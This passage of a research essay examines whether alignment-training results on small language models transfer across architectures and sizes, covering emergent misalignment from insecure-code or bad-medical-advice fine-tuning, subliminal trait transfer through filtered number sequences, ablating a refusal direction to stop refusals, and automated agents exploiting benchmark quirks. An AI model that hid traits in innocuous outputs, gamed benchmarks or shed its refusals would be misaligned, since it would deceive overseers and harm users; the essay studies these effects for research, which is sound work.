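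Adding LoRA to the projections in the 48 recurrent layers, with everything else kept the same, would settle whether adapter placement explains the missing misalignment. Researchers should first check that the model learned its task. If it was trained on bad medical advice, they should raise the learning rate until it gives such advice about as often as Qwen3-32B. If misalignment then appears only with the extra adapters, the original placement was preventing it. If it appears with both placements, the original training was too weak. If it appears with neither, the model is resistant, and repeating the test on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would show whether architecture is the reason. It would also be useful to restrict attention adapters to a quarter of the layers in Qwen3-32B, a dense model, and check whether its misalignment disappears.

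Full fine-tuning introduces another variable, though it may be a simpler way to reach every layer. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code separately with LoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same data and starting weights. Only the LoRA model became broadly misaligned. Someone who had used LoRA on a dense model and full fine-tuning on a hybrid could easily have attributed that difference to architecture.

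### Mixture-of-experts models

Comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models under LoRA poses a similar problem, because adapting one MLP is not the same as adapting hundreds of experts. Domingues and colleagues left mixture-of-experts models out of EMERGE for this reason. Schreiber and Goldstein included them and cite earlier work that found such models less vulnerable to harm from fine-tuning at small scale. They suggest that size matters more than architecture, because Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned. Their results show that routing tokens to experts does not by itself prevent misalignment. But all of their open models above 70 billion parameters are mixtures of experts, so they cannot compare these with a dense open model of similar size.

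With reinforcement learning, the effect of architecture is easier to trace. PPO and GRPO take several updates from one batch of answers, so the model in training drifts away from the version that wrote them. To correct for this, they weight each token by a ratio:

w_t = (token's probability under the current model) / (its probability under the model that wrote the answer)

A small update changes the ratio w_t slightly in a dense network, but in a mixture of experts it can send a token to different experts, so that w_t compares the outputs of two different subnetworks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that roughly 10% of tokens switch experts at each step, and that an ordinary GRPO run collapsed at step 10, with a reward of −0.95.

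Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole answer:

s = (w₁ · w₂ · … · w_n)^(1/n)

If 10 tokens in a 100-token answer switch experts and become three times as probable, while the other 90 stay the same, the product of the ratios is 59,049, but their geometric mean is only 1.12. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) says this damping is why GSPO can train mixtures of experts without storing and replaying the original routing. The clipping limit also has to be smaller, because the geometric mean varies so little that the usual 20% limit would almost never take effect.

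Averaging dilutes the bad ratios without correcting them. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) therefore introduces RSPO, which gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted a lot, alongside the sequence-level ratio. The paper reports more stable training and better final performance.

The ranking of GRPO and GSPO on a dense model could thus reverse on a mixture of experts because tokens switch experts between successive versions of the model. Researchers understand this mechanism and can check for it by counting how many tokens switch. DPO's log-ratio compares the model with the reference instead of comparing successive versions, but routing can differ between those two as well. DPO also sums the token terms, so the difference is not damped by averaging.

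### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models differ even more from the usual test models. They begin with a masked answer and fill in tokens over several passes instead of generating them from left to right. DPO relies on the exact probability of an answer, which these models don't provide, so training has to estimate it from randomly masked copies of the answer.

The noise in these estimates doesn't average out, because DPO's loss is curved, so even errors that are equally frequent in both directions raise the average loss, much as random labels do. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced this noise and then trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on preferences. Its scores rose by 4.7 points on GSM8K and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Preference training therefore works on this architecture, but the procedure had to change first, so comparing these gains with DPO's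 gains on a transformer would mix the effect of the architecture with the effect of the new procedure.

### Directions in activation space

Models with different designs might still respond alike if they represent the relevant traits in similar ways. A model's activations at one layer are several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. To find a direction for a trait, researchers take the average activations when the trait is present and subtract the average when it's absent:

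v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without it)

If a direction v in a model's activations represents a trait, adding v should produce the trait, and removing the component along v should suppress it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

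These models share a method for finding a refusal direction, but not the direction itself. Each vector came from its own model, and the vectors often have different numbers of dimensions. Two networks could also behave identically with their internal coordinates in a different order. The finding that one direction controls refusal transfers well as a claim about mechanism, but it is weak evidence about whether the same training would move two models along their directions by the same amount.

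Within one base model, researchers can compare vectors directly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that independently fine-tuned models have similar misalignment directions, and examines whether three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B also rely on the same attention heads. A shared direction doesn't guarantee shared heads, since different components can write to the same direction. It also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will have the same effect. In the Qwen2.5-32B experiment on insecure code, both runs began from the same weights, but LoRA moved the model towards the misalignment direction and full fine-tuning moved it away.

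### Do representations converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious claim, that representations become alike as models improve. It argues that models that learn enough about the same world should end up representing it similarly, whatever their design. The paper measures similarity by whether two models place the same items close together, for example whether both put cats nearer to dogs than to bridges, which avoids comparing coordinates. By this measure, agreement between language and vision models rose with the language models' ability.

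If this is right, findings should transfer better between large models than between small ones. But the agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open how much of the remaining gap is noise. Critics add that some similarity measures rise with network width even when the networks have nothing in common, so part of the trend with scale may come from the measure. Agreement about which texts are similar also doesn't guarantee that two models will respond the same way to the same gradient update in alignment training. The two adjacent OLMo-2 checkpoints responded differently even with identical answers and rewards.

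### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, is the most direct evidence that shared internals can matter to training. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. The trait transferred mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model.

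Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and that learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount g. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·g, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its parameters move by η·Jᵀ·J·g. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own is

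g · (η·Jᵀ·J·g) = η · ‖J·g‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so on any input, even a list of numbers, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it. If g increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will, to a first approximation, increase the student's preference too or leave it unchanged.

If the student has a different starting point, it has its own matrix J′, and the overlap becomes η·g·(J′ᵀ·J·g), which can have either sign, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer between different models, and it covers only small steps.

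In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to a vector. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along this vector, and training on the numbers gives the student a closely aligned one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. They then tested whether such vectors carry over between Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo 3 7B. Adding a model's own vector made it better at predicting numbers it had written with the trait, but adding Olmo's vectors to Olmo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

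### Transfer between different base models

Later experiments showed that the trait can also pass between different models, but much more weakly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of answers. A Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. Each setting had one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

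Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common. Their main models were versions of Pythia-160M that differ in initial weights, training data order or both. They trained their own models with different initial weights after discovering that the published ones had all started from the same weights. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more than every control student did, and how much the preference rose in those students.

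| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Family (Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B) | 14% | 2.5 |

The share of students above every control would rarely exceed about 6% by chance, so the trait crossed all of these gaps. A shared base model makes the effect far larger but is not necessary for transfer. Tang and colleagues call the bottom row a difference of architecture, but it is weak evidence about architecture alone, because Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B are both dense transformers and also differ in size and pretraining data.

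Tang and colleagues also contradict two claims by Blank and colleagues, that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and that it happens only with low-rank training. In Pythia, it happened with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning when the learning rate was high enough. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia family but only 5 to 36% in the OLMo family.

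The advantage of a shared base also depends on what the student learns from. Tang and colleagues ran a version in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 a different model was a better teacher than the student's own base. However, these probabilities include those of the animal's name, so the signal is less hidden. Traits also transfer between models more easily through natural-language text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two studies in which text transferred a trait to a different model more readily than numbers did, or transferred it across model families.

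### When similar representations predict similar effects

Preference data is nearly always text with a meaning, so an alignment procedure should depend less on shared internals than the number experiments do. The data can still carry more than its labels indicate. Sycophantic agreement rose in Olmo 3 after DPO on pairs written largely by Qwen models, and it rose more with the Qwen pairs alone than with the GPT-judged pairs alone. A replication on another base model should therefore use the same pairs, because generating new ones with that model would also change the procedure.

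A finding about representations supports transfer to other models when a measurement taken before training predicts what training will do to a model. For example, Blank and colleagues measured how strongly a steering vector could make the untrained model prefer each of 16 animals. This predicted how much of the preference a student would pick up, with a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen and a similar pattern in Llama and Olmo. Training also failed to instil a preference for the four animals that steering couldn't. The measurement uses each model's own vector, so it would have to be repeated on every new model. The correlation may also depend less on geometry than it seems, because in Pythia the link between steering and what the student picked up vanished once Tang and colleagues controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

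Tang and colleagues' own measure is more promising for comparing starting points. For checkpoints from one pretraining run, they could predict how much preference would pass from teacher to student by multiplying a number for each, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were. This accounted for 90 to 97% of the variation in held-out pairs. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which removes most of the interaction between teacher and student, so a few runs on a new checkpoint would help a lot in predicting the rest. Nobody has shown that this works between model families or for preference training.

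The refusal directions and the convergence results don't meet this standard. Arditi and colleagues intervened on models that were already trained, and Huh and colleagues compared how models represent their inputs. Neither group gave two models the same training to see whether they changed in the same way. Their findings give reason to expect and look for the same kinds of mechanism in a new model, but they don't provide an estimate of how large a procedure's effect will be.

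## How well small experiments predict larger ones

The most direct way to predict what a procedure will do to a large model is to run it on a small one first. Researchers can check how accurate such predictions are by running the same set of procedures at both sizes and counting how often the one that works best on the small model also works best on the large one.

### Decision accuracy

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, call this count decision accuracy. It is the share of all pairs of options for which the option that scores higher on the small model also scores higher on the large one. Here are invented scores for four methods:

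| Method | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 78 |
| B | 60 | 81 |
| C | 55 | 70 |
| D | 48 | 74 |

Four methods make six pairs. The small model ranks four pairs correctly but gets A against B and C against D wrong, so its decision accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing would average 50%. With so few methods, 67% is weak evidence that the small model is useful, because 9 of the 24 possible orders do at least that well. Decision accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of the mistakes. Choosing A based on the small test would lose three points on the large model.

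By this measure, the reversal that Li found between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is a decision accuracy of 10%. In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the 3B chat results correctly predict the order of 16 of the 22 untied pairs of methods at 8B, or 73%. They are right about all 14 pairs that set a pairwise loss against a pointwise one, but only 2 of the 8 pairs that compare two losses of the same type. Evidently, a small model can reliably rank options that differ a lot and still be no help in ranking similar ones.

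### Choosing pretraining data

The best measurements of decision accuracy come from pretraining, where developers routinely use small models to choose between training datasets. Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 data recipes, which differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination of recipe and size, or 1,050 models in all. They compared the recipes by their models' scores on ten multiple-choice tests, and treated the average of three full runs at 1 billion parameters as the correct result.

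Ranking the recipes at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which would be better at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs. The smaller models needed only about 2% of the computation, but about 60 of the 300 pairs were still ranked wrongly. Eight methods of fitting a trend across several small sizes and extrapolating it to 1 billion were no better than using a single small size with the same computation. In principle, a trend can show that one recipe will overtake another, which a single size cannot, but the fitted trends were too imprecise for this to help.

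Prediction accuracy varied a lot between tests. Tiny models gave good predictions on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly predictable from models of any size below the target. Magnusson and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the noise between seeds and the spread between recipes. A test predicts well if its noise is low or its spread is wide.

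Changing how a test is scored can make small experiments better at predicting larger ones. Accuracy records only whether the correct answer is the most probable one, so it doesn't change if that answer's probability rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 50%. When the researchers scored small models by the probability of the correct answer, decision accuracy rose from roughly chance to about 80% on two programming tests but did not improve on two maths tests. An alignment study could similarly track the probability of a safe answer on a small model that rarely gives one, though it would have to check that this predicts behaviour at the larger size.

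### How the learning rate changes the winner

*DataDecide* used a rule to set one learning rate for each model size and applied that rate to every recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that such comparisons are less fair than they look, because each dataset has its own best learning rate. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on two versions of one web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better.

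They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the loss on validation text changes by about

−η·a + ½·η²·c

where a measures how well the step's direction agrees with the direction that would reduce the validation loss, and c measures how sharply that loss curves along the way. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and c = 6, while dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 2:

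| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0097 | −0.0079 | A |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.12 | B |

At a low rate the first term dominates, and A performs better because it has the better direction. At a high rate the curvature term reverses the order.

Wang and colleagues therefore tuned the large models separately for each of 23 data recipes, as a developer would before an expensive run, and trained the small models at unusually low learning rates. The rank correlation between small models and a tuned GPT-2 Large rose from below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates to above 0.92 at very low ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, those correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%. The improvement appeared with small models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), so in this case the small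 model did not have to come from the same family as the large one. However, all three families are dense transformers, and no large model exceeded a billion parameters.

The low-rate method would be hard to use for comparing preference losses. It works for datasets because every run has the same loss, but DPO and SimPO scale their gradients differently, so the same tiny learning rate would move the model by different amounts. A tiny step would also barely change the answers a judge sees. The criticism of shared settings does apply to preference training, since SimPO's best β varied widely.

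### Why preference training may be harder to predict

Pretraining recipes often differ by several points, while many preference losses differ by one or two. Suppose that two options truly differ by δ points in the same direction at both sizes, and that single runs have a standard deviation of s. The chance that one small run of each puts them in the right order is

Φ( δ / (s·√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 2, about what Li measured for DPO, the results are:

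| True difference | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 64% |
| 2 points | 76% |
| 4 points | 92% |

So noise alone can push decision accuracy far below 80%, even if nothing about the methods depends on model size. To correctly rank two methods one point apart 90% of the time, a study would need about 13 runs of each.

The effect of model size is also harder to isolate in preference training. The models in *DataDecide* started from random weights, so no earlier training could affect how each size responded to a recipe. Preference training starts from checkpoints that may differ in more than size, and the preference pairs may suit one checkpoint better because particular models wrote the answers.

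Measuring decision accuracy for preference training would take far less compute than *DataDecide*, which used about 820,000 GPU-hours. At the running times in Li's study, DPO runs for 25 preference datasets at both 1.5B and 7B, with three seeds and four learning rates, would take about 1,900 GPU-hours and cost $5,700. The resulting figure would be more useful than one borrowed from pretraining.

### Methods found by automated researchers

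*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, provides a broad test of whether safety training developed on small models works on larger ones. For each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the target, a small instruction-tuned model. A method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of headroom it closed. Clear damage to the model's general abilities disqualified a method.

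For each failure, the researchers tested the leading methods on another benchmark the agents had never seen, then ran the best one on a larger model.

| Failure | Target model | Headroom closed by the winning method | Larger model | Size ratio | Same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | Yes |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 | Yes |
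| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 | No |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B | 2 | No |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 | Yes |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 | No |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | Yes |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B | 2 | No |
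| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | Yes |

The percentages describe only the small models. Chen and colleagues report that the larger models also improved on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. If each method had been equally likely to help or harm the larger model, all ten would have helped about once in a thousand times. In four of the ten cases, the small and large models came from different families, and one of these four had the largest size ratio. The larger models also did better than their untrained versions in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure.

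This is good evidence that the direction of these effects transfers, at least over a two- to fivefold difference in size. It is weaker evidence of how much of each effect survived, because the charts compare scores before and after training without printing the values. Some shrinkage would be likely even if a method transferred perfectly, because, as the researchers acknowledge, taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores overstates the winner. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average.

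The experiment doesn't measure decision accuracy either. It tested only one method per failure on the larger model, so another of the 150 might have done better there. Running ten methods from different parts of each ranking at both sizes would show whether results on the small model can be used to choose between methods, which is a harder test than finding one method that helps.

How broadly a study measures success on the small model also matters. When the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on it. On three others, with the same model, it closed −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4%. A method that depends on the peculiarities of one benchmark can therefore fail on others even when the model stays the same.

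An earlier Anthropic project had a less encouraging result. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) used similar agents to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the approach on a production model. The researchers had tested it there in only one simple way, so a different test might have found an improvement. But Anthropic also acknowledged that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and datasets they worked with. Even the best method recovered 94% of the available performance gap in maths but 47% in programming.

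### Delta learning before Olmo 3

The preference data for Olmo 3 was based on an idea first tested in small experiments. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if it could already write a better answer than either. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned the direction of the difference rather than the number of headings in the examples.

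The more practical test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from Ai2. The original recipe for its preference data used answers from a pool of 22 mostly strong models and had GPT-4o judge them. Geng and colleagues replaced the pool and the judge with two small models and always marked the larger one's answer as preferred.

| Starting model | Average before DPO | After DPO on original data | After DPO on Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B |
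|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.0 |

The finding also held on a second base model, pretrained on different data, which is more support than most new methods get. But the two models are close in size and had similar post-training.

The idea's own theory implies that its effect depends on the starting model. Geng and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's parameters and the correct ones, so that a perfect model has α = 1. The useful part of the signal is

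(α_chosen − α_rejected) · (1 − α_student²)

With a gap of 0.2 between the teachers, this term is 0.15 for a student at 0.5 and only 0.04 for a student at 0.9, so a strong student has less to gain from the same pairs. A second term works against the first, and it grows if the difference between the teachers' errors happens to point the same way as the student's own errors.

Gains levelled off once the quality gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 72B with answers from the 32B or 14B version made the Tülu model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because both answers were much better than the model's own, and DPO made both less likely.

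### What had to change for Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues turned to delta learning after further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. They used the same kind of text as the preferred response in each pair and took the rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, so the pairs no longer came from two weak models. They removed preferred responses that were off topic or named another developer's model, and they searched again for a learning rate and dataset size because training for too long lowered the scores.

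The team also relied on a small experiment of its own to choose prompts. Training on long reasoning texts takes a lot of compute, so the team compared mixtures of prompts using ordinary short answers and tried only the best three on the reasoning model. For the 7B version, DPO raised the average of its 17 reported scores from 62.2 to 64.3, with gains on eleven and losses on six, including both tests of following precise instructions. This shows that the DPO stage was useful, but not that delta learning beat other preference data. The team had few open reasoning models from which to build an alternative set of pairs ranked by a judge. For the non-reasoning version, it could build such a set, and it found that combining both kinds of pairs gave complementary gains.

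Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe problems that the academic experiments had not prepared them for. Trained models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Hallucination scores improved while the models seemed to hallucinate more in use, which the team traced to a bias towards long answers. One SFT checkpoint scored lower than another but ended up far ahead after DPO, so choosing the higher-scoring checkpoint before DPO would have been a mistake.

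### Delta learning on other models

In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on the same data, Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, left a mixture-of-experts model less accurate than it had been after SFT. This did not happen on a dense model. Mixtures of experts usually have a mechanism that spreads the workload evenly between experts, and the developers had set theirs for the much higher learning rates of pretraining and SFT. DPO helped once they switched the mechanism off. The first attempt alone would have suggested that delta learning fails on this architecture.

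Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the strongest evidence that results from one model don't generally transfer to others. They trained six instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on one set of prompts. The answers came either from many models and were assessed by a judge, or from a single pair of models, one larger than the other. The judged data improved all six on average. With answers from the pair Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, about half of the six got worse, and the rest stayed level or gained much less than with the judged data. On OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the judged data added 4.8 points, while data from single pairs lowered the score by 0.1 points on average.

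Their explanation is that a fixed pair of writers gives the answer away. If the larger model shows some habit of style in a share p₁ of its answers and the smaller model in a share p₂, a guess based on that habit alone identifies the preferred answer with probability

½ + ½ · |p₁ − p₂|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer from the bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by learning to favor bullet points instead of better answers. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score for three of the four models tested. This fits the explanation, though scores stayed well below those from judged data.

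These results conflict with the earlier success on OLMo-2-7B. The cause is unclear because the experiments differ in the size of the trained model, the models that wrote the answers, and the tests. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Curci and colleagues also saw the problem on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training OLMo-2-1B on the original Qwen 2.5 pairs, and OLMo-2-7B on the newer ones, would separate the effect of the trained model's size from the effect of which models wrote the answers.

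### What the successful cases share

The successes all involve limited differences in model size. The pretraining studies mostly predict results for models six to fourteen times larger than the small ones, the automated researchers' methods worked across a size difference of at most 4.7 times, and delta learning carried over from 8B models to Olmo 3's 7B and 32B models. None of them supports extrapolating from a 7B model to a frontier model.

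The small models could also do the tasks well enough to show a difference. Chen and colleagues explicitly required this, accepting a benchmark only if the untrained target scored between 5% and 90%. Magnusson and colleagues got useful predictions about programming only after switching to a score that could be distinguished from noise.

Most of the successes involved retuning. Magnusson and colleagues used a rule to adjust the learning rate for each model size, Wang and colleagues tuned every large model, and Ettinger and colleagues ran new searches. The automated researchers' methods seem to have worked without retuning, perhaps because they only had to beat an untrained model. Six of those ten transfers were between models of the same family, which helps keep other things equal, but the other four and the low-learning-rate results show that a shared family isn't always necessary.

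These examples probably make transfer look more reliable than it is. A developer that tries a small-model finding on a large model has good reason to publish if the finding holds and little reason if it doesn't. Suppose labs try 20 findings at a larger scale and 10 succeed. If they publish nine of the successes and two of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 82% when the true rate is 50%. *DataDecide* largely avoids this bias because it scores every pair of recipes, including those the small models predicted incorrectly.

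## When a study may reasonably fix one small base model

Researchers who start every run from the same small model can defend that choice with an argument that has five premises:

1. The question is about the difference between procedures, such as two losses or two datasets.
2. Using one model for every procedure removes differences between models from the comparison.
3. The model can show the effect.
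4. Each procedure gets a fair chance to find good settings.
5. The conclusion covers only that model, or other evidence shows that the interaction between procedure and model is small.

If all five conditions hold, the study is sound and a second model is optional. Asking about a difference and sharing a checkpoint are easy conditions to meet. Most problems in the experiments so far came from models that couldn't show the effect, unequal tuning, and conclusions about untested models.

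### Objections to the first four premises

A choice between two datasets of equal cost depends only on the difference between their results. But one dataset can beat the other by three points while both leave the model too unsafe to release. If the question is whether a model is safe enough, the argument for fixing one small base model doesn't apply, and researchers should test the model that people will use.

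Sharing a model matters because models often differ more than procedures do. Li's untrained Qwen models scored 31.2% at 1.5B and 75.8% at 7B. Anyone who tried one dataset on each would start with a gap of about 45 points that had nothing to do with the data. Using one model for both removes this gap but leaves the interaction in place:

measured difference = average difference over models + this model's deviation from that average + noise

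More runs on the same model reduce the noise but can't separate the first two terms. No experiment on a single model can answer this objection, so the argument needs a premise about the scope of the conclusion.

The runs must also start from the same checkpoint, taken just before the training step being studied. In their study of trustworthiness, Li and colleagues ran PPO and DPO from the same SFT model, so differences between those two methods don't come from earlier training. Their comparison with the model before SFT is harder to interpret because it includes the effect of SFT, which caused most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes from under 40% to over 80%.

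When a study finds no effect, it is hard to tell whether the procedure doesn't work or the model is too weak to show the effect. It helps to add a positive control, which is a procedure that should certainly change the score, such as SFT on correct answers. If even that changes nothing, the null result is uninformative. The control has to use the same test as the study, since a model may show an effect on one test and not on another. At 7B, the scores of Li's methods spanned 9.4 points on GSM8K but only 0.7 on three tests of general reasoning. A positive control still can't reveal an effect that appears only in larger models, as misalignment from insecure code may.

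Li defends using each DPO variant's published default settings. Practitioners often do the same, and tuning 20 variants separately would require many more training runs. This is reasonable if the study asks what users will get from the defaults. It doesn't show which method is better, because the defaults come from other models and data. In Li's study, CISPO, a variant of GRPO, lowered the 0.5B model's score from 19.6% to 0.15%. Its updates hit the clipping limit 73 to 85% of the time across the two sizes tested, and its KL divergence became undefined. The score reflects a failed run, and anyone who saw it would change the settings before judging the method.

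Failed tuning isn't always so visible. SPPO, another variant, diverged to a loss of 84 and still finished third of 20. A fair comparison therefore needs a search over settings for every method, and the search should widen whenever the best value lies at the edge of the range. The winning settings then need to be rerun with new seeds, because the best of 12 equally good settings will look, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations better than it is.

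### Internal and external validity

A study is internally valid if its procedure caused the observed difference, and externally valid if the finding also holds for other people, places or, in this case, models. Fixing one model helps with internal validity but not external validity, which critics often say small-model studies lack.

Psychologists have heard the same complaint about laboratory experiments for decades. Mook answered it in a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*, arguing that many experiments aren't meant to generalise. Some test what a theory predicts should happen in the laboratory, and others show what can occur, even if it rarely does. A textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research*, gives the example of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told people to harm someone. Few people ever face that situation, but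 the experiments help explain why such things have happened. If researchers want to know whether violent television makes children aggressive, the programmes in the study should resemble real ones.

This defence has a limit. *Unjustified generalization* points out that a tightly controlled experiment can prove that X can cause Y without showing how much of Y in the world is due to X. Its example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a stereotype about their group. The effect seems to shrink as the experiments more closely resemble real high-stakes exams.

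Many studies of emergent misalignment can establish that an effect occurs, but not how common it is in practice. For example, fine-tuning a small model on nothing but bad medical advice can show that narrow training sometimes causes broad harm, but not how often a developer's ordinary training does so, because hardly any developer trains on such data.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

A study of one model runs into problems when it draws a conclusion about models in general. The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and shows 20 of each to a group of volunteers. The usual statistical test checks whether new volunteers would show the same difference with the same 40 words. With enough volunteers, it will nearly always find that they would, since any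 two lists of 20 words differ a little. A conclusion about nouns and verbs in general also requires that the difference would recur with new words.

In alignment research, the base models correspond to the words and the seeds to the volunteers. Suppose two procedures are equally good on average, but the difference between them varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 3 points, and runs of the same procedure on the same model have a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher picks one model, runs five seeds of each procedure and tests the difference against the noise between seeds. The result will be significant about two times in three, although the average difference across models is zero. With 20 seeds of each, it will be significant more than 80% of the time. Extra seeds make this false positive more likely because the researcher measures the difference on that one model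 more precisely.

Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found errors of this size. In extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been.

Each of those significant results would be true of the chosen model. The error is in wording them too broadly, which is the main complaint in Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis*. Yarkoni argues that psychologists routinely allow for variation between people, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend their conclusions to cover new ones. The sweeping claims in their papers then have little connection to the statistics.

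Psychologists have published replies to both Clark and Yarkoni.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, objected to how researchers had applied Clark's critique. According to lecture slides by Schuurman (2011), they argued that the bias arises because each condition uses different words, and that carefully matching the words greatly reduces it. Using the same checkpoint for both procedures is the closest possible match, so the argument supports sharing a model. Matching removes the model effect, but a model can still respond unusually well to one of the two procedures, so the argument doesn't justify generalising from that model to others.

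The cost of correcting for the fallacy is another concern. Clark's remedy combines F₁, the test statistic across people, with F₂, the test statistic across words:

minF′ = F₁ · F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

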